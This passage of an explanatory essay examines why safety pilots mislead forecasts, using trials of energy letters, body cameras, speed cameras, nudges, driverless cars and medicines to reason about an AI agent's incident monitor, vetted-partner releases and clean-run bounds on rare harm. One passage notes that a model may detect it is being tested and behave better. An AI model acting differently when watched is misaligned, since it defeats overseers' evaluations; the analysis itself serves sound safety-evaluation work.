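$$D_i \perp \big(Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\big) \mid X_i$$

$D_i$ indicates whether person $i$ was in the study, $X_i$ is what the analyst has measured about that person, and $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$ is the treatment's effect on them. The line means that among people with the same $X$, being in the study is unrelated to how much the treatment helps. The study must also include some people with each relevant value of $X$, which is the overlap condition again.

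Judea Pearl and the computer scientist Elias Bareinboim reach the same calculation from causal diagrams. In its simplest form, their transport formula is

$$P^*(y \mid do(t)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(t), z)\, P^*(z)$$

Here $do(t)$ means that the developer sets the monitor to on or off, as the coin toss did, and $z$ is the user's experience. The formula combines the incident rate at each level of experience in the pilot with the share of users at that level in full deployment. Putting in the monitored rates gives 0.00155.

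The formula is valid if, in a diagram of what causes incidents, every difference between volunteers and the full user base affects incidents only through $z$. If caution also differs and affects incidents on its own, adjusting for experience is not enough. This simple adjustment also should not be used for anything the monitor itself changes, such as how many tasks people attempt once it starts interrupting them.

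Allcott's condition is slightly weaker than the one the transport formula needs, because it concerns only the treatment's effect. It would be enough for predicting how many incidents the monitor prevents. Predicting how many incidents remain requires that volunteers and non-volunteers with the same experience have the same incident rate with the monitor on.

### The utilities that went first

Allcott could test the condition because he had results from 111 sites that used nearly the same treatment. Opower, an American company, sends letters to households on behalf of their electricity utilities. The letters compare a household's electricity use with that of its 100 nearest neighbours in houses of similar size, and suggest ways to save. It is easy to leave a random control group out of a mailing, so almost every utility did. The 111 randomised trials that had begun by February 2013 covered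 8.6 million households at 58 utilities.

The households received the letters without signing up for them, and in an average programme only about 0.6% of recipients cancelled them in the first year. But each utility chose whether to buy the programme and which of its customers to start with.

Allcott used the records of about 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the average effect at the next 101. Adjusted for how often the letters went out, the reduction in electricity use at the first ten sites was 1.67%. He then reweighted these households to resemble those at the later sites on the characteristics that had influenced the effect: usage relative to neighbours, electric heating, a swimming pool and floor area. The reweighted forecast was 1.66%, but the true average at the later sites was 1.26%.

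So reweighting closed almost none of the gap. A second method, which assumed that the effect changes linearly with each characteristic, gave a worse forecast, 1.92%. More of the later homes had electric heating, and such homes had saved more in the early trials, so the method predicted a larger effect when the real one was smaller. For a national programme, the two errors would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million and $920 million. Allcott also made a separate forecast for each later site and found no correlation between the forecasts and the results.

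These were unusually good conditions for forecasting. Ten large randomised trials around the country had agreed that the letters worked, and they did work later too. The forecast was wrong about the size of the effect because of which utilities had gone first:

- Utilities often began with customers who used a lot of electricity and so had more to save. When a utility added another group of customers, the effect was on average 0.09 percentage points smaller than in the group before, and much of that drop came from moving on to lighter users.
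- Places with higher incomes and stronger environmental politics were more likely to adopt the programme early, and people there responded more to the letters.
- For-profit utilities mostly waited for evidence from elsewhere or for stricter conservation rules. Their customers saved less, perhaps because they paid less attention to letters from a company they did not much trust.

Only in the first of these did anyone deliberately pick the customers who would respond best. Opower's co-founder told Allcott that the company had talked to 50 to 100 utilities to get its first ten, and neither side knew then where the letters would work best. A developer can therefore end up with pilot sites where its measure works better than it would elsewhere, just by working with whoever says yes.

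Allcott could not use the household records to correct for a utility's ownership, since every household at a site has the same utility. Even when he added the utilities' own characteristics, they explained just under a third of the decline from earlier to later sites. On those characteristics, 61 of the 101 later sites fell outside the range covered by the first ten, so overlap failed for sites although it looked reasonable for households. A World Bank blog post on an earlier version of the paper notes that observing every characteristic that might matter is notoriously hard.

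Adding more sites helped less than one might expect. A single site can predict the result at another only if the treatment works equally well at both. With many sites, the differences between them need only average out, but this requires that sites be chosen almost at random. Allcott compared forecasts based on the earliest sites to join with forecasts based on the same number of sites drawn at random. The forecasts from the earliest sites remained worse until all but the last 10 to 30 sites were included.

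Randomisation is still useful. Allcott found that a randomised result from elsewhere was more accurate than a non-randomised estimate from the site itself. At the first ten sites, a simple comparison of electricity use before and after the letters gave a saving of 2.92%, when the true saving was 1.67%. That error is about three times as large as the error from reweighting the early trials to predict the later sites.

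Allcott recounts two large trials from the 1990s that show how the bias can matter when a treatment is dangerous. They tested carotid endarterectomy, an operation on a diseased artery in the neck, and accepted only surgeons with experience of the procedure and a record of few deaths. The results favoured the operation, and its use nearly doubled. But death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been the better choice for some patients. The organisers had good reason to insist on safe surgeons, and the same reasoning leads a developer to pilot an agent at companies with strong IT departments, which can restore a deleted file or spot a strange log entry. Those departments are a support factor that the next few thousand customers may lack.

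The bias can also make a pilot understate a measure's effect. Allcott points out that an organisation keen enough to host a trial may already have other effective programmes, which leaves less for a new one to achieve. A monitor tested at a company that already reviews every command could look nearly useless there but prevent a great deal of harm elsewhere.

### Rialto and Washington

Police body cameras owed a lot of their reputation as a safety measure to one small department. *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force* (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2014) reports a trial in Rialto, a Californian city of about 100,000 people. All 54 front-line officers took part for a year from February 2012. Each week the researchers randomly assigned whole shifts, 988 in total, to have cameras or not. Officers used force 8 times in the 489 shifts with cameras and 17 times in the 499 shifts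 without.

There was about half as much force in shifts with cameras, but there were only 25 incidents in total. The estimated ratio of force without cameras to force with them is 2.08, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.91 to 4.78, which includes 1, meaning no effect. The researchers also calculated a standardised difference in rates per contact with the public, which was statistically significant. Complaints were too rare to compare, with two in camera shifts and one in the others.

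Rialto was also an unusually willing site. Its police chief, William Farrar, co-authored the study with Ariel and colleagues, and the camera manufacturer Taser worked with them to equip the officers. This doesn't imply that anyone cheated, but a chief who helps design a trial of cameras will probably do more to make sure that officers wear them, switch them on and expect somebody to watch the footage than a chief who buys cameras because the city council insisted.

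The much larger trial in Washington, DC found no such effect. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock followed 2,224 officers across the whole city. The police department randomly assigned 1,189 of them to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without. The researchers tracked each district for about seven months after its cameras arrived. Officers mostly kept to their assignments. Those with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, and the others uploaded about 14.

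The best estimate was that cameras raised recorded uses of force by 74 per 1,000 officers a year, with a standard error of 87 and a 95% interval from about 97 fewer to 245 more. The estimated rise in complaints was 57 per 1,000 officers, with a standard error of 41, which is also compatible with no change. Because officers were randomly assigned within each of the seven police districts, Yokum and colleagues treat the trial as seven small experiments, none of which showed a significant effect.

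The evidence does not establish that Rialto's willingness produced its result, or that Washington's size revealed this. Rialto's confidence interval includes no effect, so luck could explain much of the difference between the two cities' results. Yokum and colleagues offer other explanations for what they found in Washington. Bystanders' phones and street cameras may already have had whatever effect cameras can have, and officers without cameras often answered calls alongside officers who wore them. Yokum and colleagues found no support for either explanation when they checked night-time incidents, which other cameras are less likely to record, and overall trends before and after the cameras arrived. They also mention a series of British and American trials in which the use of force seemed to rise at some sites and fall at others.

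That last finding is probably the most useful for anyone planning a pilot, because if the effect varies that much from place to place, even a precise result from one department is a weak forecast for the next. Washington is also just one department, and Yokum and colleagues limit their conclusion mainly to places like it.

### Starting after a bad year

Britain's speed cameras show how the choice of date can make a safety measure look more effective than it is. From 2000, eight pilot areas could pay for their cameras out of the fines, and the government then extended the scheme to other areas. *The national safety camera programme*, by Gains, Nordstrom and colleagues, evaluated the 38 areas that had joined by the fourth year. It found 42% fewer people killed or seriously injured at camera sites, but did not correct that figure for regression to the mean.

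Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusually high count to be followed by a more ordinary one. If 1,000 stretches of road are equally dangerous, with an average of four collisions each every three years, about 51 of them will have eight or more collisions in a given three-year period by chance. Those 51 will average 8.7. If the council puts a camera on each of them and the cameras have no effect, the average for those stretches will still fall to four over the next three years, and the council will report a fall of 54%.

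Real roads differ in danger, so a high count is partly bad luck and partly a bad road. A standard correction mixes the site's own count $x$ with the average $\mu$ for similar roads:

$$\hat{m} = k\mu + (1-k)x, \qquad k = \frac{\mu}{\mu + \sigma^2}$$

$\hat{m}$ is the collision count expected in the next period without a camera, and $\sigma^2$ is how much the true danger varies between roads. If $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are both 4, then $k$ is one half, and the expected count at a site that had nine collisions is 6.5. A fall from nine to 6.5 is therefore no evidence that the camera works. The correction requires data on similar roads and a record of which years' collisions were used to choose the site.

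Allsop (2010), in *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras*, a review for the motoring charity the RAC Foundation, explains that officials had put many cameras where casualties had recently been unusually high. An appendix to the official evaluation tried to measure how this affected the results at a small set of sites. According to TransportXtra's *If we want safer roads we need higher standards*, an article critical of official claims about cameras, the estimated reduction in fatal and serious collisions there fell from 50% to 20% once the analysts allowed for regression to the mean. So three fifths of the apparent reduction would have happened without the cameras. The sites may not have been representative, so it would be a mistake to apply that fraction to the whole country.

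Even after allowing for regression to the mean, the national trend and drivers who changed route, Allsop estimated that cameras at more than 4,000 sites had spared about 1,000 people from death or serious injury in the year to March 2004, with a range of 800 to 1,300. He called the allowance for these factors important but hard to estimate, and his later work supports this. TransportXtra's *DfT endorses new method to measure speed camera impacts* reports that he changed his assumption about which years' collisions had led officials to choose each site. The change, of a year or so, lowered his estimate of the fall in fatal and serious collisions across nine areas from 27% to 22%, a reduction of almost a fifth. He accepted that the lower figure might still include some regression to the mean.

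Agencies can publish uncorrected figures for years. From 2010, Transport Scotland's annual bulletins compared the three years before cameras were installed with the latest three years at more than 400 sites. The agency acknowledged that the bulletins did not allow for the general trend or regression to the mean.

AI developers also tend to add safeguards after a run of failures. OpenAI added a monitor in response to failures by its long-running model, and several quiet weeks followed. If those failures came in an unlucky cluster, part of the improvement would have happened without the monitor. OpenAI's replay of the earlier situations avoids this problem because it tests the new safeguards on the same cases that had gone wrong.

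The coin toss protects the invented pilot's 60% against this problem. Even if the developer had started the four weeks just after a run of incidents, any later fall would have affected monitored and unmonitored tasks alike. The incident rates would still be too low, though, and a forecast of 1,600 or 3,100 incidents a day depends on them. A longer record from before the pilot would help show whether it had started after an unusual run. In Rialto, officers used force 70, 65 and 67 times in the three years before the trial, so a return to normal is a poor explanation for the 25 incidents during it. But 17 of the 25 came in shifts without cameras, about half the number expected from the earlier years, so something had also changed when the cameras were off.

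### Which results get published

Readers see only the pilot results that somebody chose to publish. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, measured how much this can matter for nudges, which are small changes to a letter, form or website meant to influence what people do. They obtained all 126 randomised trials, including the failures, run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, teams that test such changes for governments. The trials covered 23 million people. They compared these with nudge trials in academic journals, taken from two earlier reviews.

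In the journals, the average nudge raised take-up (the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged) by 8.7 percentage points, an increase of 33.4%. In the nudge units' complete records, the increase was 1.4 points, or 8.0%. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by trials that were too small. Most of the rest came from differences in the nudges themselves, such as their subject and how they were supposed to work.

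Selective publication exaggerates effects more when trials are small. Suppose a nudge truly adds 1.4 points and a trial estimates its effect with a standard error of 2 points. The estimate must exceed 3.9 points to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant results, every published success for this nudge will report at least 2.8 times the true effect, even if the researchers made no mistakes. A larger trial has a lower threshold, so the estimates that pass it can be closer to the true effect.

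The nudge units' 1.4-point gain is useful, since it is an 8% increase from rewording a letter, which costs little. It would disappoint only someone who had planned on 8.7 points. A similar shortfall in a safety measure is more serious, because the developer may already have relied on the larger number to switch on a dangerous power.

Selection of this kind can also happen inside one company, without any journal. Suppose the developer of the office agent had tried five different monitors, each on 30,000 tasks, and every one truly cut incidents by 50%. Each trial would average 30 incidents, give or take about five. The best of the five would average about 24, the number recorded in the invented pilot. If the company announced only that monitor, it would claim a 60% cut in incidents. Nothing in the announcement would be false, but retesting the monitor on fresh tasks would probably bring the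 figure back towards 50%. Outsiders therefore need to know how many other pilots were run before they can judge a published one.

### Releases to vetted partners

In 2026, several leading developers gave vetted partners access to a new model before a wider public. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI with GPT-5.6 Sol and Google with Gemini 4 Argon. Such a release is a pilot in which the developer selects users for trustworthiness, much as the organisers of the carotid trials selected surgeons. This is a sensible precaution for a model that could help someone break into computer systems, because it limits the harm while the developer is still learning. However, it also excludes from the pilot the people whom the safeguards are mainly meant to stop.

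Vetted partners can find faults in a safety measure, and their good intentions do not weaken the evidence of those faults. Skilled partners probably find more failures than the public would, because they set harder tasks and check the answers.

Partners are also well placed to find false refusals, in which a safeguard blocks legitimate work. A security engineer who asks for help reproducing a flaw in her own company's software sends a request that looks a lot like an attacker's, so a safeguard that is too strict will block her long before it blocks someone drafting a letter. The refusal rate among partners is therefore likely to overstate the rate for ordinary users, but reweighting can help if the partners also bring enough ordinary tasks.

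A pilot with vetted users can show little about whether the safeguards hold against determined misuse. Suppose that at full deployment one in 10,000 of the office agent's tasks comes from somebody trying to misuse it, or 200 attempts a day. A pilot of 60,000 tasks from the same mix of people would include about six attempts, and if vetting works perfectly, it would include none. The pilot's records would then be identical whether the safeguards stop 95% of such attempts at full deployment, letting ten through each day, or only 5%, letting 190 through. As with payments, reweighting cannot help.

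A developer who adjusts safeguards mainly in response to partner feedback will also tend to loosen them. Legitimate users notice wrongful refusals and have reason to complain about them, but nobody reports the misuse that would have succeeded, because nobody in the group attempted it. Each loosening will therefore look like an improvement in the data from that phase. Some of these changes may well be right, but the developer needs other evidence to tell which.

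Paid attackers can supply some of the missing attacks, and a developer can run their tests alongside the partner phase. These testers are also a selected group, who work for a limited time, use the methods they know and have no victim in mind. The results depend heavily on how strong their attacks are, as in Anthropic's tests of its browser agent.

When a developer then opens the model to more people, as OpenAI did with Sol, the first new customers may closely resemble the partners, so a first week with little misuse would be weak evidence about the people who come later. If the developer also loosens a safeguard on the same day, a rise in misuse could come from the new users, the looser safeguard or both. The developer could separate the two effects by keeping the old safeguard for a random share of the new accounts.

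## What a clean pilot says about rare harm

Reviewers found no serious incidents in the hypothetical pilot's 60,000 tasks. The developer would like to conclude that serious incidents will be very rare at 2 million tasks a day. The strength of the evidence for that conclusion depends mainly on the number of tasks in the pilot.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every task carries the same small chance $p$ of a serious incident, and that the outcome of one task has no bearing on the next. The chance that $n$ tasks all pass without a serious incident is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves reasonably open, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

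$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

At full deployment the monitor will cover every task, so the relevant part of the pilot is the 30,000 tasks with the monitor on. None of them had a serious incident, so by the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious incidents is about 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. At 2 million tasks a day, a rate at that limit would mean 200 serious incidents a day.

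| True rate of serious incidents | Per day at full volume | Chance that 30,000 tasks include none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 5% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 67 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 74% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 | 97% |

The 95% describes how the method performs. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 or higher, at most one in 20 pilots of this size would be clean. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 1 in 10,000, because that probability also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the pilot.

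The unmonitored tasks were clean too. If the developer assumes that the monitor never makes a serious incident more likely, all 60,000 tasks count and the limit falls to 100 a day. The limit doubles if reviewers would notice only half of all serious incidents. It covers only tasks like those in the pilot, so payments and email still need the separate bounds worked out earlier.

Roughly, the rule is that it takes three clean periods to rule out more than one incident per period. The developer would need 6 million clean tasks, or three days at full volume, to bring the limit down to one serious incident a day, and three clean years at full volume to bring it down to one a year.

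### Tasks that share a cause

A thousand people brought those 30,000 monitored tasks, about 30 each. Suppose that serious incidents happen mostly to people who keep the only copy of their accounts in a folder the agent can delete. Thirty clean tasks from someone without such a folder are then worth little more than one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction to this problem:

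$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of tasks per person and $\rho$ measures how similar the outcomes of one person's tasks are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the 30,000 tasks carry about as much information as 7,700 independent ones, and the limit rises from 200 a day to 780. If $\rho$ is 1, they carry only as much as 1,000 independent tasks, and the limit is 6,000 a day. Kaur warns that putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into such a formula is only a first approximation. A pilot without serious incidents also gives no estimate of $\rho$ for them, so the developer has to use an estimate from minor incidents or guess.

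Test suites have the same problem when they contain many variations on a few themes. *AgentS4D* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, builds its cases from 76 source tasks. It calculates its margins of error by resampling whole source tasks, each with all its derived cases, so that ten versions of one task do not count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

A single cause can also affect every user at once. A faulty update or a newly published attack might produce 700 serious incidents in one afternoon and none for the rest of the year, which averages about two a day. The pilot's useful sample size for this kind of harm is closer to four weeks than to 30,000 tasks.

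### Surviving the first day

The developer may care less about the rate than about the chance of getting through the first day of full deployment without a serious incident. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out the equivalent for software in aircraft and other critical systems. They imagined an observer who has no idea of the failure rate $\lambda$ and treats every value as equally likely, which statisticians call a flat prior. After a time $t$ without failure, Bayes' theorem turns this into the distribution $t e^{-\lambda t}$. The chance of surviving a further time $s$ is the average of $e^{-\lambda s}$ over that distribution:

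$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda s}\, t e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

The formula also works almost exactly when counting tasks instead of hours. The agent has completed 30,000 tasks without harm and will do 2 million on its first day at full volume, so its chance of a clean first day is 30,000/2,030,000, or about 1.5%. It has an even chance of completing another 30,000 tasks without harm, which would take about 22 minutes at full volume.

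That forecast is too pessimistic for most real systems. A flat prior gives a failure rate near one in two as much weight as one near one in a million, and Littlewood and Strigini concede that this is unrealistic, so they tried more favourable priors. In one example, the software must have an even chance of running for 1 million hours without failing, and it has run for 1,000 hours without a failure. An observer must already have given it a 46% chance of lasting a million hours to conclude that it meets the requirement, because the clean test raises that chance by only four percentage points.

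Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on this work and found its basic message still valid. But they objected to reading it as setting a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect. By then, cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt shifted to whether the test set-up and the procedure for deciding what counts as a failure could be trusted.

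### Prior confidence and gradual extension

Since prior confidence does so much of the work, there is a good case for stating it openly. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, do this for driverless vehicles. They ask an assessor for one number, $P$, the probability before operation starts that the system has no fault capable of causing a mishap. They do not ask how often mishaps would occur if there were such a fault. Instead they assume whichever rate $q$ gives the worst forecast. After $t$ clean tasks, the chance of $s$ more is then at least

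$$\min_q \; \frac{P + (1-P)(1-q)^{t+s}}{P + (1-P)(1-q)^{t}}$$

With $P$ at 0.92, a clean record gives 95% confidence that five times as much further operation will also be free of serious incidents, compared with 17% under the flat prior. The invented pilot's 30,000 clean tasks would therefore justify another 150,000. If those were also clean, the total of 180,000 would justify 900,000 more, and if those were clean, the developer could run another 5.4 million, nearly three days at full volume. Each extension carries at most a 5% risk of a serious incident. If the developer is right about $P$, the total risk of a serious incident is at most 8%, however long the operation continues.

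The pilot would add almost no support for going straight to full volume. The first day alone at full volume is 67 times the size of the monitored half of the pilot, and for 95% confidence in an extension that large, $P$ would have to be only slightly below 95% before the pilot began.

Extensions also run out sooner when use is growing. Bishop and colleagues show that if a fleet gains the same number of vehicles every month, a five-fold extension in mileage becomes a 1.45-fold extension in time, so one clean year justifies about a year and a half more.

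All of this depends on having grounds for $P$. Bishop and colleagues mention good development practice and extensive checking, but treat how much confidence these deserve as a separate problem. Past failures give some reason for caution. They recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) adds the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where advance safety assessments were badly wrong. Even a modest doubt can dominate the result. In an example from Strigini (2025), an assessor is 90% sure that the chance of a mishap is 1 in 10 million per mission, but allows a 10% possibility that it is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 1 in 1,000.

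A simple system, such as a device that brakes a factory vehicle when an obstacle is too close, could plausibly have no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues do not expect this of a car that relies on machine learning and drives on any public road, and an office agent built on a language model is surely in the same category as the car. For such systems, they suggest stating confidence that the rate of dangerous failures is below some very low bound. This helps only while planned use is short. If the bound is 1 failure per 100 million tasks, the risk of at least one failure is up to 2% over one day of 2 million tasks, but up to about 45% over 30 days.

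The argument also requires that the system and its use stay the same, and that future tasks come from the same mix as past ones. Data from summer driving, for example, can't support a forecast for winter. Strictly, the count of clean tasks starts again if the developer updates the model. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later methods that let operation before a change count towards the changed system, provided there is good reason to think the change was an improvement. That seems possible to show for a small repair to a monitor, but much harder for a new model that behaves differently.

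### Whether the monitor prevented anything

The invented pilot gives almost no evidence about whether the monitor itself prevents serious incidents, which is a separate question from whether the agent and monitor together are safe. It recorded no serious incidents in the half with the monitor and none in the half without it. The true rate in either half could be anything from zero to about 1 in 10,000, so at full volume the monitor might prevent 200 serious incidents a day, prevent none, or even cause some.

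A trial can measure the effect only if enough serious incidents occur. Let $p_0$ be the rate without the monitor and $p_1$ the rate with it. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each half of the trial needs about

$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2 \; \frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

tasks. If the unmonitored rate is 1 in 100,000 and the monitor halves it, $n$ is about 4.7 million. The whole trial would be 157 times the size of the pilot. Kaur gives 4,670 per half for detecting a halving from 1 in 100, which is the same calculation at a rate a thousand times higher.

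In both cases the unmonitored half has to produce about 47 incidents. A larger trial does not avoid this, since its purpose is to let enough incidents occur. A developer who wants this evidence for a grave harm would have to leave millions of tasks unprotected and wait for about 47 people to suffer it. Few developers would or should agree to that, so they will usually launch without direct proof that a safety measure prevents the worst outcomes.

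Littlewood and Strigini explain why multiplying failure rates usually gives too optimistic an estimate. If the agent attempts something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks and the monitor misses one bad action in ten, the combined rate is one in a million only if the two failures are independent. Engineers have had separate teams write the same program, hoping that the versions would fail on different inputs, but the versions failed together more often than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A task confusing enough to lead the agent into a disaster may well confuse the monitor too, especially if both are language models.

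### Rates too low for a clean test

Kaur's preprint offers a way to work out before a test which harm rates a clean result could say anything useful about. It compares two possibilities: that the harm rate is $p$, or that it is some acceptable fraction $r$ of $p$. A clean run of $n$ independent trials changes the odds of the higher rate by a factor of

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n \approx e^{-np(1-r)}$$

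A factor of 1 leaves the odds where they were, and a factor of 0.5 halves them. Suppose the tester wants a factor of $\tau$ or lower and can afford at most $N$ trials. A clean result can achieve this only if the harm rate in question is above

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N(1-r)}$$

In Kaur's worked example, $N$ is 100,000 and both $r$ and $\tau$ are 0.5. The boundary is $0.693/50{,}000$, or about 1.4 in 100,000. If the harm is rarer than that, no clean test within the budget can halve the odds that the rate is $p$ rather than $p/2$.

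For the 30,000 monitored tasks, the boundary is 4.6 in 100,000, or 92 serious incidents a day. A factor of 0.5 is also a weak standard. Kaur derives $\tau$ from the stakes. Someone who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a factor of 0.01. With that factor, the pilot's boundary is about 610 serious incidents a day.

The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and the boundary depends on the budget and on the choice of a demanding task, telling a harm rate from half that rate. A clean test below the boundary still rules out much higher rates, and Kaur argues against dismissing clean results altogether. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, 299 clean trials are enough to bring the chance of wrongly passing the system below 5%. At 1 in 10,000, it takes 29,956, and the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100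 prompts.

Skilled attackers can lower the boundary, because they make harm more likely when a system is unsafe. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against nine unsafe systems in ten but only one safe system in ten. By Kaur's arithmetic, one failed campaign is then as informative as roughly 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. These success rates are illustrative. A tester would have to estimate the real ones, partly by trying the campaign on a system already known to be unsafe. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the attacker sends. If the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, the failed campaign is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

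### Driverless cars

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, researchers at the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. About one person dies on American roads per 100 million miles driven. The rule of three therefore gives about 275 million miles without a death. Strigini (2021) converts this into 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour for 12.5 years.

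Kalra and Paddock's figure no longer looks out of reach. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But the figure is for miles driven without any deaths, and Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because, it says, it has not driven far enough for the result to be statistically significant.

For more common harms, Waymo's record is strong. In the five metropolitan areas it analyses, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. More detailed figures, which cover 220.6 million miles up to March 2026, imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 50. That gap is too large to be due to chance. The comparison needs no unprotected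 control group because the human rate comes from police records. Waymo analyses its own record, but it uses crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator, and it publishes the data for others to check.

These comparisons cover only surface streets. Waymo excludes freeways from its human benchmarks and describes its own freeway mileage as still limited. It reweights the benchmarks to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but this adds no data on crashes at 65 miles an hour. The city data can't show whether freeways are safer for Waymo's cars, because there are no junctions or pedestrians, or more dangerous, because a mistake at that speed is more likely to kill. The cities also get no significant snow, and analysts have pointed out that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

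One response is to estimate risk separately for each kind of driving. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components in vehicles, estimates failure probabilities situation by situation. But each estimate then relies on fewer miles. Waymo combines miles from different software versions to avoid a similar problem, since splitting them would leave too few for reliable comparisons. Its record is therefore an average over several versions, some no longer in use, though recent versions have driven most of the miles.

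### Medicines after approval

The rule of three comes from medical statistics, where Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in 1983. If none of 3,000 patients in a drug's trials suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If a million people later take the drug, up to 1,000 could suffer liver failure.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2017) examined 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2001 and 2010. After approval, 71 of them (32%) were withdrawn from the market, received a new boxed warning (the agency's most prominent kind), or were the subject of a formal safety communication. The median time from approval to a drug's first such event was 4.2 years.

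Only three of the drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons, so most of the affected drugs stayed in use with better warnings. The 32% figure is based on regulatory action and doesn't measure how many people were harmed. Small trials can't fully explain the figure either, because doctors also prescribe drugs to older and sicker patients than those in the trials, often for longer. Still, all of these drugs had gone through a far more formal process than most AI pilots, and regulators later found something about a third of them that they thought doctors or patients needed to know.

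### Near misses and minor incidents

When serious harm is too rare to count, people often count a more common event that seems related to it. Safety researchers call such events, like near misses or moments when a human driver had to take over, leading indicators, and they call accidents lagging indicators. Bishop and colleagues regard the link between the two as a major open concern.

The invented pilot recorded 84 incidents, none of them serious. Suppose the same fixed fraction of incidents turn serious with and without the monitor. By the rule of three, that fraction is at most 3/84, or 3.6%. Multiplying this by the monitored rate of 0.8 incidents per 1,000 tasks gives at most 57 serious incidents a day, ignoring the uncertainty in the 0.8. This limit is much lower than 200 only because of the added assumption that the monitor prevents serious incidents as effectively as minor ones, which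 the pilot could not test.

The assumption is reasonable when the same events cause both minor and serious harm, and luck decides which. If the agent deletes a folder, the harm may be minor or serious depending on whether a backup exists, and a monitor that stops deletions prevents both. The assumption fails when serious harm has other causes, such as a fraud spread over several harmless-looking steps, which the same monitor would miss.

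Waymo's figures allow a rough check because they cover several levels of severity. Up to March 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 94% fewer with a serious injury or death. Forecasting the second figure from the first would have underestimated the reduction. But the second figure is based on only about three serious crashes, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 82% to 99%, so the two reductions could be equal. The type of crash made a clearer difference. Crashes at junctions in which an airbag went off were down 95%, but rear-end crashes were down only 42%. A safety team that tracked only rear-end crashes would have badly underestimated the benefit.

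Very minor events can also dominate the count. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported to the regulator, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile an hour. A total that includes these collisions largely measures minor damage.

A safety measure can also change the number of near misses without changing the harm. A monitor that pauses a session just before a deletion turns what would have been an incident into a near miss, and staff who must fill in a form for every pause may stop reporting some of them. The developer would do better to define near misses by what the agent tried to do and count them from logs.

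Near misses are probably most useful for finding faults to repair. Bishop and colleagues cite a result showing that if each accident or near miss gives engineers some chance of removing the fault behind it, the total number of accidents over a system's life has an upper bound. They warn that this may not hold for machine learning, where an attempted repair can make other behaviour worse and the failure rate may fluctuate without improving. Even a successful repair produces a changed system, which has not yet completed any clean tasks.

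## What changes when the measure covers everyone

The forecasts so far have assumed that the monitor would work at 2 million tasks a day as it did in the pilot, which had 3,000. But full volume can change the measure and how people respond to it. A different team may run the monitor, with far more alerts to read. There will no longer be an unmonitored half of the tasks to compare against, as there was in the pilot. Many more agents will run at once, and attackers will have more to gain from getting past the monitor.

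### When someone else runs it

In 2009 Kenya's government announced that it would pay for schools to hire teachers on fixed-term contracts, outside the civil service. In earlier trials in Kenya and India, such teachers had raised test scores at fairly low cost. In theory, schools would renew only good teachers' contracts, and teachers without permanent jobs would have a reason to work hard.

*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of the idea in 192 government primary schools from June 2010 to October 2011. The researchers randomly assigned 64 schools to receive a contract teacher through the Ministry of Education, 64 to receive one through World Vision Kenya, the local branch of an international charity, and 64 to receive none. The charity and the ministry offered the same contracts on the same timetable.

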